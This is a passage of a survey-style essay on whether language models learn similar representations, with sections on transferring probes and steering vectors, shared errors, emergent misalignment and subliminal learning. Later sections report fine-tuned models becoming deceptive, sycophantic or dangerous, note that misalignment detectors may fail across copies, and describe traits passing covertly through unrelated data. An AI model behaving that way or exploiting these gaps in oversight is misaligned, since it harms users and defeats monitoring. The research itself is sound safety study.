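These networks were tiny and had only one task. If the multitask scaling hypothesis is right, large language models have less freedom in what they learn. The modular addition result doesn't show how often large models learn different algorithms for the same task, but it shows that a network's answers aren't enough to identify its algorithm, even when they are correct on every input.

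Kumar, Clune and colleagues, in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), found a difference of this kind in networks that each generate a single image. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so researchers can draw what every neuron computes as a picture. The group compared networks evolved in an open-ended search with networks trained by gradient descent to produce the same images. The evolved networks tended to build an image from coherent parts, while the gradient-trained ones split the same information into disordered, overlapping pieces, which the group calls a fractured entangled representation.

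Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may have the same flaw and that it may limit how well they generalise or learn new things. Their experiment can't establish this, because reproducing one image puts few constraints on a network and language models learn from far more varied data. The comparison does separate the final output from the process that produced it. This is hard with commercial models because developers rarely use different methods to train two models to the same behaviour.

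Even a single model may not have one definite circuit to compare. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied how Mamba-2 handles the special marker at the start of a text. Mamba models have a gate that controls how strongly each token changes the running state, and it opens unusually wide for this marker and for line breaks. Mamba-2 groups channels into heads, and the channels in each head share one gate. In a model with 2.7 billion parameters, Jiang and Zhang selected the 254 heads whose gates responded specifically to the start marker, about 5% of the total. They then selected the 254 heads with the highest activations. Only 13 heads were in both sets.

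Disabling the original set raised the loss on the first eight tokens of a text by 1.7 nats more than disabling random sets of the same size, and disabling the other set raised it by 2.4 nats more. (An increase of one nat means that the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7.) The shared heads don't account for all of this harm. Jiang and Zhang tested two model sizes on two kinds of prediction, and in all four cases at least one of the sets still mattered after they had removed the shared heads from it.

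Disabling the original set of heads also reduced the model's success at finding a piece of information planted in a 1,024-token text from 30 out of 30 attempts to none. But altering the gate signal that Jiang and Zhang used to select these heads changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The signal therefore identified important heads but was not the main way they affected predictions.

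Jiang and Zhang did not see the same pattern in Mamba-1, where every channel has its own gate, or in four Pythia transformers. They suspect that sharing a gate spreads the computation over overlapping sets of heads, but Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 differ in other ways that could also explain the difference. The largest models they tested had under 3 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to much larger ones.

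A researcher testing universality could find one set of heads in one model and a different set in another, and wrongly conclude that the models work differently when both models contain both sets. Jiang and Zhang recommend selecting components by a second method, then disabling the components that only one method selected. In their experiments, this took only two additional runs.

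## Do interpretability tools built on one model work on another?

Interpretability researchers usually fit their tools to the activations of a single model. These tools include probes, which read properties such as sentiment from the activations, and steering vectors, which are directions added to the activations to change the output, for instance to make the model answer in French. Two models can share features and still store them along different directions, so a tool that works on one model may fail on another.

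Researchers who report that a tool "transfers" can mean three things:

- Refitting. They repeat the method on the new model, using the new model's own activations.
- Mapping. They learn a map between the two models' activations and use it to convert a tool they have already fitted.
- Direct reuse. They apply the fitted tool, or a finding such as the best layer for steering, to the new model without changing it.

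These results are evidence of different degrees of convergence. Refitting a sentiment probe works on any model whose activations separate positive from negative reviews, even if it has little else in common with the original. Mapping the probe from one model to another works only if the concept lies where the map predicts, so the two models must relate the concept to other inputs in similar ways. Reusing the probe unchanged also requires the models to have the same axes.

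### The mapping rules

Suppose that h_A and h_B are the activations of models A and B for the same text, and that a matrix M and a shift b approximately turn one into the other:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

M has a row for each unit of B and a column for each unit of A, so the two layers can have different widths. Steering model A adds a vector d to h_A, and the map turns the steered activations into

M(h_A + d) + b = (M h_A + b) + M d

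The shift b is the same with and without steering, so the equivalent steering vector for model B is M d.

A probe with weights w gives the activations h_A the score w · h_A. On model B, only h_B is available, so using the same probe means converting h_B back into A's activations. This takes a map in the opposite direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. Substituting it gives

w · h_A ≈ w · (N h_B + c) = (Nᵀ w) · h_B + w · c

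The probe for model B therefore has weights Nᵀ w, where Nᵀ is N with its rows and columns swapped. The constant w · c shifts every score by the same amount, so it affects where to set the threshold but not how the probe ranks texts.

Steering vectors and probes follow different rules because a steering vector is a change in the activations and a probe measures such changes. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies a length by 100 and divides the price per unit of length by 100, so the total price stays the same. In the same way, if B's activations are stretched along some direction relative to A's, the steering vector has to grow along that direction and the probe's weight has to shrink.

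The earlier example with four inputs shows what happens when a probe is converted with the steering rule. For the stretched copy, M halves the first coordinate and doubles the second, and N does the reverse. A steering vector (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 2), but a probe (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5). The original probe gives inputs A, B, C and D the scores 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the converted probe gives their stretched versions the same scores. Converting the probe with the steering rule would instead produce the scores 4.5, −3.5, 3.5 and −4.5, so the probe would separate A and C from B and D rather than A and B from C and D.

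If the map is a rotation, N is the transpose of M, so Nᵀ = M and both rules give the same vector. The choice of rule matters only when the map stretches some directions more than others.

Fitting M and N requires both models' activations on the same texts, but no labels for the concept. Researchers fit N separately or train the two maps together, because M has no inverse when the models' widths differ. Because the maps learn from neutral text, they can't learn the concept itself. This avoids the main weakness of task-trained stitching layers, which can produce the right answers even when the two networks rely on different information. However, a map may convert a concept badly if the neutral text rarely involves it.

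### Models of one family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, mapped activations between models of different sizes in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families, using pairs that split text into the same tokens. For each pair, they trained a map in each direction together on web text, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other. The maps lost some information, particularly towards the larger model. When they ran the early layers of Gemma 2 2B and finished the computation in Gemma 2 9B, the prediction loss was 39% higher than the 9B model's own. In the opposite direction, the loss was 8% higher than the 2B model's.

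Averaged over eight classification datasets, a probe trained on activations from the 70-million-parameter Pythia was about as accurate on the 160-million-parameter Pythia as one trained on the larger model. Probes that used only a few SAE features also did much better than probes that used random features, but they did poorly on the datasets about programming code and languages until they were retrained on the larger model.

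The steering experiment tried to change the language of the response. For each of 20 European languages, the group took the difference between a model's average activations on text in that language and on the English equivalent. They then steered the model on 163 prompts that didn't ask for any particular language and counted the responses in the target language. The group recalculated the steering strength in the receiving model, so this step still needed some text in the target language. The results for some of the languages were:

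| Language | 2B model, own vector | 2B model, vector from 9B | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 69% | 60% | 7% | 56% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Transferred vectors worked almost as well as the model's own for German but failed for Hungarian and Latvian, even in the 2B model, whose own vectors for these languages worked. Chen and colleagues found that transfer worked better for languages more common in web text. The maps were trained on such text, which may have contained too little Hungarian for them to convert its direction correctly. Or the models themselves may represent rare languages less consistently. Training the maps on text with more Hungarian would help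 distinguish these explanations.

The French and Italian results show a problem with measuring a transferred vector's effect as a ratio to that of the model's own vector. The 9B model's own vectors for these languages barely worked, and the transferred ones worked much better. The group capped the ratio at 1 when summarising its results, so these cases count as perfect transfer even though the model's own vectors were a poor standard of comparison.

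Steering the models to follow formatting instructions transferred less well. The group used the instruction-tuned Gemma models and took the steering vector from the last token of each prompt, which is part of the chat template. Web text doesn't contain such tokens, so the group suspects the maps never learned to convert them.

Both mapping rules apply to an SAE, because its encoder directions detect features, as probes do, and its decoder directions write features back into the activations, as steering vectors do. Converting an SAE from Gemma 2 2B to 9B raised the share of variation it failed to explain from 21% to 42%. In Pythia the share rose from 17% to 52%. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because a converted SAE can represent only as many dimensions as the smaller model has.

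Converted SAEs are more useful as a starting point for training. Starting from the converted SAE, an SAE for the larger Pythia reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation. This saving depends on already having an SAE for the smaller model, and it disappears for small dictionaries, because training the map then takes more computation than it saves.

To find out which features survive the conversion, the group used a language model to rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content, for example by replacing a list of fruit with a list of animals. Features that were active in every version counted as structural, and the others as semantic. In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, but semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. The group suggests that the larger model uses its extra dimensions mainly for more specific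 meanings, which would have no counterpart in the smaller one.

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a map between two models without running either on any text. A language model represents each input token with a vector called an embedding, and scores each possible next token using a vector called an unembedding. For each model in the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, they sampled 20,000 tokens and calculated the cosine similarities between their vectors. These similarities were highly correlated between most models in the same family. The exceptions were Gemma 2 and the input embeddings of the larger Llama 3 models, which use separate vectors for input and output.

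The group then fitted a linear map between two models' unembeddings on 100,000 tokens and applied it to steering vectors from the hidden layers. Vectors mapped this way from Llama 3 1B and 3B could steer the 8B model. The method seems to conflict with the rules above. Unembeddings produce scores, so they should carry over like probes, but the method applies their map to steering vectors. It can work if the true map is close to a rotation, because the two rules then agree.

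### Models of different families

Tests within one model family can't show whether transfer depends on a shared developer, tokenizer and training data. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) moved probes and steering vectors between three instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted each map between two models on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text and compared activations only at the last token, so the models didn't need to split text the same way.

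They also compared a range of directions within each model:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the average activations for two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews. Σ describes how the activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that avoids this variation, and a large λ gives the direction of Δμ. Suppose positive reviews raise two units by the same average amount, but one also varies a lot with the length of the review. A good probe relies mainly on the steadier unit, but a steering vector that reproduces the difference between positive and negative reviews has to raise both.

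Sadeghi and Becker scaled the directions so that each disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences equally. They then measured how well each direction detected a concept and how much it steered the output. Their detection score was the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best probe scored 0.96 to 0.98, but Δμ scored only 0.60 to 0.89. Directions closer to Δμ steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21–64% as strongly as Δμ. For sentiment it steered about as well as Δμ, so using one direction for both detection and steering is a much worse mistake for some concepts than for others.

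The pair then converted both tools between all three models, using the appropriate rule for each, and compared them with the receiving model's own:

| Concept | Converted probe: share of own above-chance performance | Converted steering vector: share of own effect |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 81–91% | 44–69% |
| Sentiment | 86–91% | 65–93% |
| "Unknown" (no correct answer within reach) | 89–96% | 30–79% |

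Across truthfulness and sentiment, the probe kept more of its performance than the steering vector in 11 of 12 cases. But the two percentages measure different things, and a nearly perfect probe can lose much of its margin with only a small drop in its score. On a scale that corrects for this, the converted probes kept 65–79% and beat the steering vectors in 9 of 12 cases. By the researchers' preset criteria, only three of the 12 cases were clear enough to classify. Part of the steering loss may also come from the maps, which predicted activations much worse on the truthfulness and sentiment texts (R² of 0.13–0.47) than on neutral text (0.48–0.70).

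Using the wrong rule sometimes eliminated most or all of a tool's performance. Probes converted to Gemma with the steering rule kept between −10% and 17% of their performance. Steering vectors converted from Gemma with the probe rule kept between −13% and 7%, so a few pushed slightly in the wrong direction. The wrong rule usually did less damage between Llama and Qwen. A rotation, for which the two rules agree, converted probes about as well as the probe rule in 10 of 12 cases but did worse on sentiment probes converted to Gemma. These results suggest that Gemma's activations are unevenly stretched relative to the other models' and that Llama's and Qwen's are closer to rotations of each other.

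*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested rotations on a larger scale, with a different kind of vector. For each word in the vocabulary, Murphy and Brostow calculated the change in a layer's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many contexts. They call these vectors the model's J-space. Computing it requires ordinary text (256 passages of 128 tokens for most models) but no examples of particular concepts.

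Researchers fitted a rotation between two models' J-spaces on 6,000 words and used it to convert the vectors of 300 other words. A steering vector for "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor", so they compared how the converted vector and the receiving model's own vector affected 2,499 other words. Across 56 ordered pairs of models from five families, the rank correlation between these effects was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late layers. The best linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation did 92% as well. The correlation vanished when the researchers matched the words at random.

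Most of the linear map's improvement came from rescaling individual directions. Adjusting the rotation for how much each model's vectors vary along each direction raised the correlations to 0.84 and 0.77. This fits the difficulties with Gemma in the other study. Murphy and Brostow also tested a map between unembeddings, similar to the one Lee and colleagues used. It reached 0.68 in the middle and late layers but only 0.44–0.48 in earlier layers, where the J-space rotation reached 0.85–0.86. Unembeddings therefore seem to be a poor guide to a model's early layers, at least across families.

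Murphy and Brostow partly explain why a rotation might work so well. Most language models normalise the activations before each computation, which removes their overall length. Without this step, different weights in the next computation could undo an uneven stretching of the activations. Normalisation prevents that, and so fixes the angles within each model. It doesn't explain why two independently trained models would have similar angles, for which they offer the Platonic hypothesis as a conjecture. Their language-model experiments used models without instruction training, and words that all the models treat as single tokens.

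### From text models to image models

The same study also moved vectors between modalities. In one experiment, the researchers took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama 3.1 8B, which learned only from text, and rotated it into Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. They added it to the network's representation of one half of a picture of two dogs. In similar tests with various objects, Qwen3-VL named the new object in the steered half 92% of the time, compared with 100% for its own vector and under 0.1% without steering. In the image generator SDXL, converted vectors replaced the object named in the prompt in 55% of images, compared with 89% for SDXL's own vectors.

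Both of these systems learned from images paired with text, which could explain the match. Murphy and Brostow repeated the test with 19 image classifiers trained only on photographs and 1,000 category numbers, with no text. Vectors could be transferred in both directions for all 437 pairs of a classifier and a language model. But the converted vectors had only 20% to 23% as much effect as the receiving model's own vectors, and about two thirds of that effect also raised closely related categories. A vector for one breed of dog would also favour other breeds, for example. This matches the earlier finding that image and text models agree more on broad categories than on fine detail.

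Image models that learn without labels, such as DINOv2, showed no such alignment in J-space, even though their activations align with those of language models. Murphy and Brostow suggest that the method requires a network trained end to end to output words or categories.

### Recurrent and other architectures

Moving interpretability tools to a different architecture is harder, because the model may handle information in parts that a transformer doesn't have. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) refitted three transformer methods on the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV.

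A steering experiment compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text, and RWKV-v5 7B with Llama 2 7B. The steering vectors were computed from pairs of multiple-choice answers for seven behaviours, such as flattering agreement with the user. Steering worked in the recurrent models, though often somewhat less than in the transformers. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and steering had little effect on either model for some behaviours. RWKV's behaviour changed less than Llama 2's, but more consistently.

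A recurrent model can also be steered through its running state, which a transformer lacks. The group computed the difference between RWKV's states after the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English" and added it to the state once, just before the model answered a request for a story about dogs. The model then wrote a story in French about a dog. Steering the state and the activations together had slightly more effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of the two effects, perhaps because changing the activations already changes the state.

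The tuned lens is a linear map, trained separately for each layer, that turns the layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. Its predictions improved steadily with depth in Mamba and RWKV, as they do in transformers. In Mamba's early layers, however, the lens mostly returned the input token, because Mamba uses the same table of vectors for input and output. Early-layer predictions therefore don't mean the same thing in every model.

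The probing test used models that the group had trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and falsely when it contained "Bob". The group trained probes on easy questions with "Alice", then tested whether the probes could still identify the correct answers to hard questions with "Bob". On the same scale as before, logistic-regression probes scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM, averaged over 11 tasks. On both models, they scored 0.96 or higher on sentiment but were close to guessing on modular addition. Detectors that flagged unusual activations did slightly worse on Mamba than on BTLM.

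Paulo and colleagues didn't test methods for finding circuits. The later studies of induction in Mamba and of important heads in Mamba-2 suggest that such methods can run on state-space models but may not give a single answer.

All of these are examples of refitting, so they don't establish that a transformer's probe or steering vector would work on Mamba after conversion. Pythia and Mamba would be a good pair for testing this, and for stitching. Murphy and Brostow cite two preprints from August 2026 on moving activations and steering vectors across architectures. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists transferability beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

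A mixture-of-experts model still passes activations from layer to layer, so probes and steering vectors should be easy to refit. Findings about individual components are less likely to carry over, because each token uses only some of the experts. Many steering vectors come from the last token of a prompt, but a diffusion model revises a whole sequence at once, so researchers would have to decide at which positions and stage of the revision to fit and apply the vector.

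### Reusing a tool without changes

Two independently trained models have different axes and often different widths, so a direction from one usually means nothing in the other. Reusing a tool directly is realistic mainly when one model started from the other's weights. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Kissane and colleagues that sparse autoencoders usually transfer between a base model and its chat version. Lee and colleagues found that the similarities between token embeddings in Llama 3 models had correlations near 1 with those in their instruction-tuned versions, which also suggests that instruction tuning leaves much of the geometry intact. Transfer is probably less reliable on chat template tokens, since base models rarely encounter them.

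Dream-7B is a diffusion model that started from Qwen2.5's weights, so applying Qwen2.5's probes to it unchanged would also test whether the directions remained after training with the new objective.

Findings about which layers to use have carried over between models better than tools fitted to one model. Paulo and colleagues compared two recurrent models and two transformers, and steering worked best in the middle layers of all four. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer about 44% of the way through each of their three models before running any experiments. Averaged over the concepts, the best probe at that layer scored within 0.004 of the best probe at any of the ten depths they tried.

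### What a check costs

| Kind of transfer | Between which models | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting | Transformers and recurrent models of up to 7 billion parameters | Labelled texts, run through the new model |
| Mapping within a family | Different sizes of Pythia, GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 | Shared text or a shared vocabulary, plus labelled test texts |
| Mapping between families | Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia and OLMo | About 13,000 neutral texts or 6,000 shared words, plus labelled test texts |
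| Mapping from text to image models | Language models with Qwen3-VL, SDXL and image classifiers; partial for classifiers | About 600 to 7,000 shared words or category names, plus test images |
| Direct reuse | Base models and their chat versions | Labelled test texts only |

The maps take little computation to train. Chen and colleagues estimate that training one for the Pythia pair took about 1% of the computation needed to train an SAE on the larger model, not counting the computation used to collect the activations. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on CPUs, and their whole study took about 24 hours of computing, with each job using two large GPUs.

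Most of the effort in converting a tool from one model to another goes into testing how well it works. The test requires labelled data, a tool built directly on the receiving model as an upper reference, and a random direction or a map fitted on mismatched pairs as a lower reference. Steering vectors also need to be compared under the same limit on side effects, since a strong enough push in almost any direction changes the output. If labelled texts are already available, refitting a sentiment probe takes little more than running them through the new model, so converting the old probe saves almost no work.

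Mapping saves more when the tool takes a lot of compute to train, as an SAE does, or when the labels depend on the model. To label questions as "unknown", Sadeghi and Becker had each model answer 4,000 questions six times and checked whether any answer was correct. The models agreed only moderately on which questions they couldn't answer, so one model's labels would be a poor substitute for another's. The converted "unknown" probes still kept 89–96% of the receiving model's own above-chance performance.

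## Do models with similar representations behave alike?

Similarity scores don't measure how later layers use a representation, so two networks can match at one layer and still answer differently. Suppose two networks both place the four inputs of the earlier worked example at (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), so every measure rates the two layers as identical. One network answers "yes" when the first coordinate is positive, as it is for A and B. The other answers "yes" when the second coordinate is positive, as it is for A and C. They disagree about B and C, half of the inputs. Networks can also give the same answers but compute them differently, as with the Clock and Pizza algorithms. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether similar representations go with similar behaviour in practice.

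### Sixteen language models on 800 questions

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 instruction-tuned models from eight families on 800 questions, 200 each from benchmarks of school mathematics (GSM8K), science (ARC-Challenge), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and everyday common sense (HellaSwag). Fourteen of the models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used the other two, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, to check the results at a larger scale. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt and calculated linear CKA for all 91 pairs of the smaller models.

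To find where in the networks the similarity lies, Usama and Chang trained probes to predict from a layer's activations whether the model would answer correctly. They treated the first layer where the probe beat chance as the point where the decision forms. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, and the gap was larger than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 model pairs. They conclude that models encode questions alike but turn them into answers differently.

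The size of this drop is uncertain. The same paper reports an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 unless the two averages cover different layers. The last layers also prepare the prediction of the next token, and models with different vocabularies could do this differently without reasoning differently. Usama and Chang argue that the drop fits stitching experiments, but Bansal and colleagues joined image networks at every depth with little loss of accuracy.

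The models' representations were also more similar on questions that most of them got wrong. CKA was 0.897 on the 201 hard questions (at most four of the 14 models correct) and 0.830 on the 224 easy ones (at least ten correct). Neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard questions (0.645 against 0.584), and the gap in CKA persisted with the two largest models. If similarity came from a shared understanding of the world, it should be highest on the questions the models answer correctly.

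However, the pattern depends on the subject. The gap was 0.110 in science and 0.084 for misconceptions, but only 0.007 for common sense. In mathematics it reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard questions and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike. They acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

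For the other subjects, they suggest that a model's attention spreads more evenly over the prompt when a question is hard, which reduces the differences between models. In six models, attention was more spread out on questions that fewer models solved, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in absolute value. These correlations don't establish that the spread causes the similarity.

Usama and Chang also found that CKA between two models was higher on questions they answered differently (0.951) than on those they answered the same way (0.906). This is the most direct evidence that CKA doesn't predict agreement, but the two sets of questions differ in size, and CKA's chance level rises as the number of inputs falls. CKA was 0.912 on the five questions that all 14 models solved, but that value is probably almost entirely due to the small sample.

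A property that a probe can detect in several models may have little effect on their answers. A probe trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct was 66% accurate on other models, only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). Removing the directions that the probes relied on changed 1.5% of answers in a test on very few questions and 5.5% in a larger one.

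### What untrained networks score

Usama and Chang then compared networks with random weights. Across all 800 questions, pairs of untrained networks had a higher average CKA than pairs of trained ones (0.864 against 0.612) and a higher neighbour overlap (0.592 against 0.435). Chance would give an overlap below 0.01, so network width can't explain these overlaps. A likely reason is that attention with random weights roughly averages the tokens of a prompt, so prompts with similar wording end up close together in any such network.

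Untrained networks reach about the same CKA as the 0.875 measured before the decision forms, so that score isn't evidence that the models learned the same thing. It may come from the design that all transformers share and from the text of the prompts. The models may also be more similar on hard questions because training changed their processing least there, not because they share a misunderstanding. Measuring the similarity of untrained networks separately on hard and easy questions would test this. If it were also higher on the hard ones, the cause would be the wording of the questions rather than the models' failure to answer them.

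Usama and Chang infer that training drives models apart from a similar starting point. The scores don't establish this, because untrained networks may be similar in how they represent wording, while trained ones are similar in how they represent meaning. The trained networks' lower score could then reflect a more useful kind of similarity. The averages also come from question sets of different sizes, so 0.864 is only a rough baseline for the scores on hard and easy questions.

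### Shared mistakes

Researchers can also compare models' behaviour without looking at activations. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the group counted only questions that both models got wrong and checked whether they chose the same wrong answer.

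When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more, but so did more accurate models. In the regression for Helm, the expected agreement between two models from different companies rises from 0.60 for models of average accuracy to 0.74 if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only 0.02. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as capability increases.

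Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. Errors in the answer key would also inflate agreement among accurate models, because models that chose the right answer would count as sharing a mistake. Some models may have undisclosed connections. One from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues know of no stated connection between them.

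Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks an answer correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. They also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, while independent random rankings would leave out 0.3%. Some of that difference is legitimate, since the models may agree that certain applicants fit the job poorly.

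Kim and colleagues suggest that similar representations might explain these shared errors, but they didn't measure representations. Shared training text could produce both.

### Misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is a useful test of shared behaviour because nobody trains a model to generalise this way. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced it in GPT-4o and found a stronger effect from training on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance.

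Other models vary much more. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) took 12 open models from four families, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, and fine-tuned one version of each on insecure code and another on secure code. They had the models complete 240 neutral sentences, scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10, and measured how much lower the insecure-code version scored. The average difference was 3.74 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, 2.38 for GPT-4o, and 1.02 and 1.21 for two runs of Qwen3-235B with different seeds. Three models showed a significant effect in only one of their two runs, and the remaining seven in neither. But after training on reckless medical advice, all 12 became measurably less aligned.

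Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, excluding questions from the field of the training data. Models differ in how often they misbehave before fine-tuning, so the group reports

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, a rise from 20% to 40% is a shift of 0.25, a quarter of the possible increase. The table shows the average over the datasets for all eight behaviours and for three of them.

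| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | 0.223 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 | 0.116 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 | 0.173 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | 0.011 |
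| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The tendency appears in models from several developers, but its strength and form differ between models. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B have nearly the same overall shift, but Gemma's comes much more from deception and Qwen's more from sycophancy. Part of Ministral's large shift may be a loss of ability, since its scores on capability tests also fell by almost 7 percentage points.

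The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may be due to its architecture, which combines attention with state-space layers. The group fine-tuned all the models with LoRA, which trains small adapters added to frozen weights. In Qwen3.8, LoRA left the state-space components in 48 of 64 layers unchanged. The adapters did train normally, so the developer's own training may instead have made the model harder to misalign. Fine-tuning all of its weights would help distinguish the two explanations.

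The studies disagree about whether larger models are more susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein found that they were (a correlation of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice), but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship in models of up to 70 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study in which medical data made about 42% of Qwen3-32B's answers misaligned, compared with 0–9% of Qwen3-8B's. In the table, however, the 8B model has the slightly larger shift. A rate measured on one model with one dataset therefore does not reliably predict the rate in another model, even one from the same family.

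Representations do help predict which prompts fine-tuning will affect within a model. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, ran six models from the Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families on 822 prompts before fine-tuning. They measured how far each prompt's activation lay from the average activation of the harmful training data. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These figures somewhat overstate the relationship, because the researchers averaged prompts in bins and reported the best layer.

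If two models represent the same prompts as similar to each other, training both on the same data should make them misbehave on similar prompts. This would link representation to behaviour, but testing it requires comparing the models directly.

The same study found that the internal direction associated with misbehaviour can differ between copies of the same model trained on different data. In OLMo, the direction from training on bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the direction from bad financial advice, but −0.04 with the direction from insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical copy made it misbehave more. A detector built on one misaligned copy may therefore fail even on another copy of the same model.

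### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning depends on details that similarity scores largely miss. In the main experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), a "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any references to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, and the student also came to prefer owls. This worked when the teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when they started from different ones.

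A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Let θ be the base model's weights, and suppose the teacher's weights are θ + δ, where δ is a small change that carries the trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how the output responds to each weight. A student that starts at θ and takes one small training step towards the teacher's output changes its weights by

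ηJᵀJδ

where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this change with δ is η‖Jδ‖², which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's change, or at least not away from it, even on inputs unrelated to the trait. A different base model has other weights in other roles, so δ has no particular meaning there and the guarantee disappears.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the effect in terms of activations. They found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector. Adding such a vector makes the model talk about the animal and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. Filtering removes mentions of the animal but not the changes to the numbers, which depend on the particular model. Vectors from Qwen2.5-7B helped Qwen predict number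 sequences written by a steered copy of itself, but vectors from OLMo-3-7B made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

This is compatible with steering vectors transferring between models, since a converted vector for "dog" can have the intended effect in another model without the same side effects on unrelated tokens. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that training on similar data doesn't by itself produce the structures linking a preference to such side effects, so the teacher and student need to start from very similar networks.

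The effect can also transfer skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that had learned to count letters answered unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers was 16.8 percentage points more accurate at counting letters than the base model. Training only the attention weights in both models raised the gain to 32.5 points. A student based on the Nemotron model barely differed from its control, with an accuracy of 9.5% compared with 9.3%.

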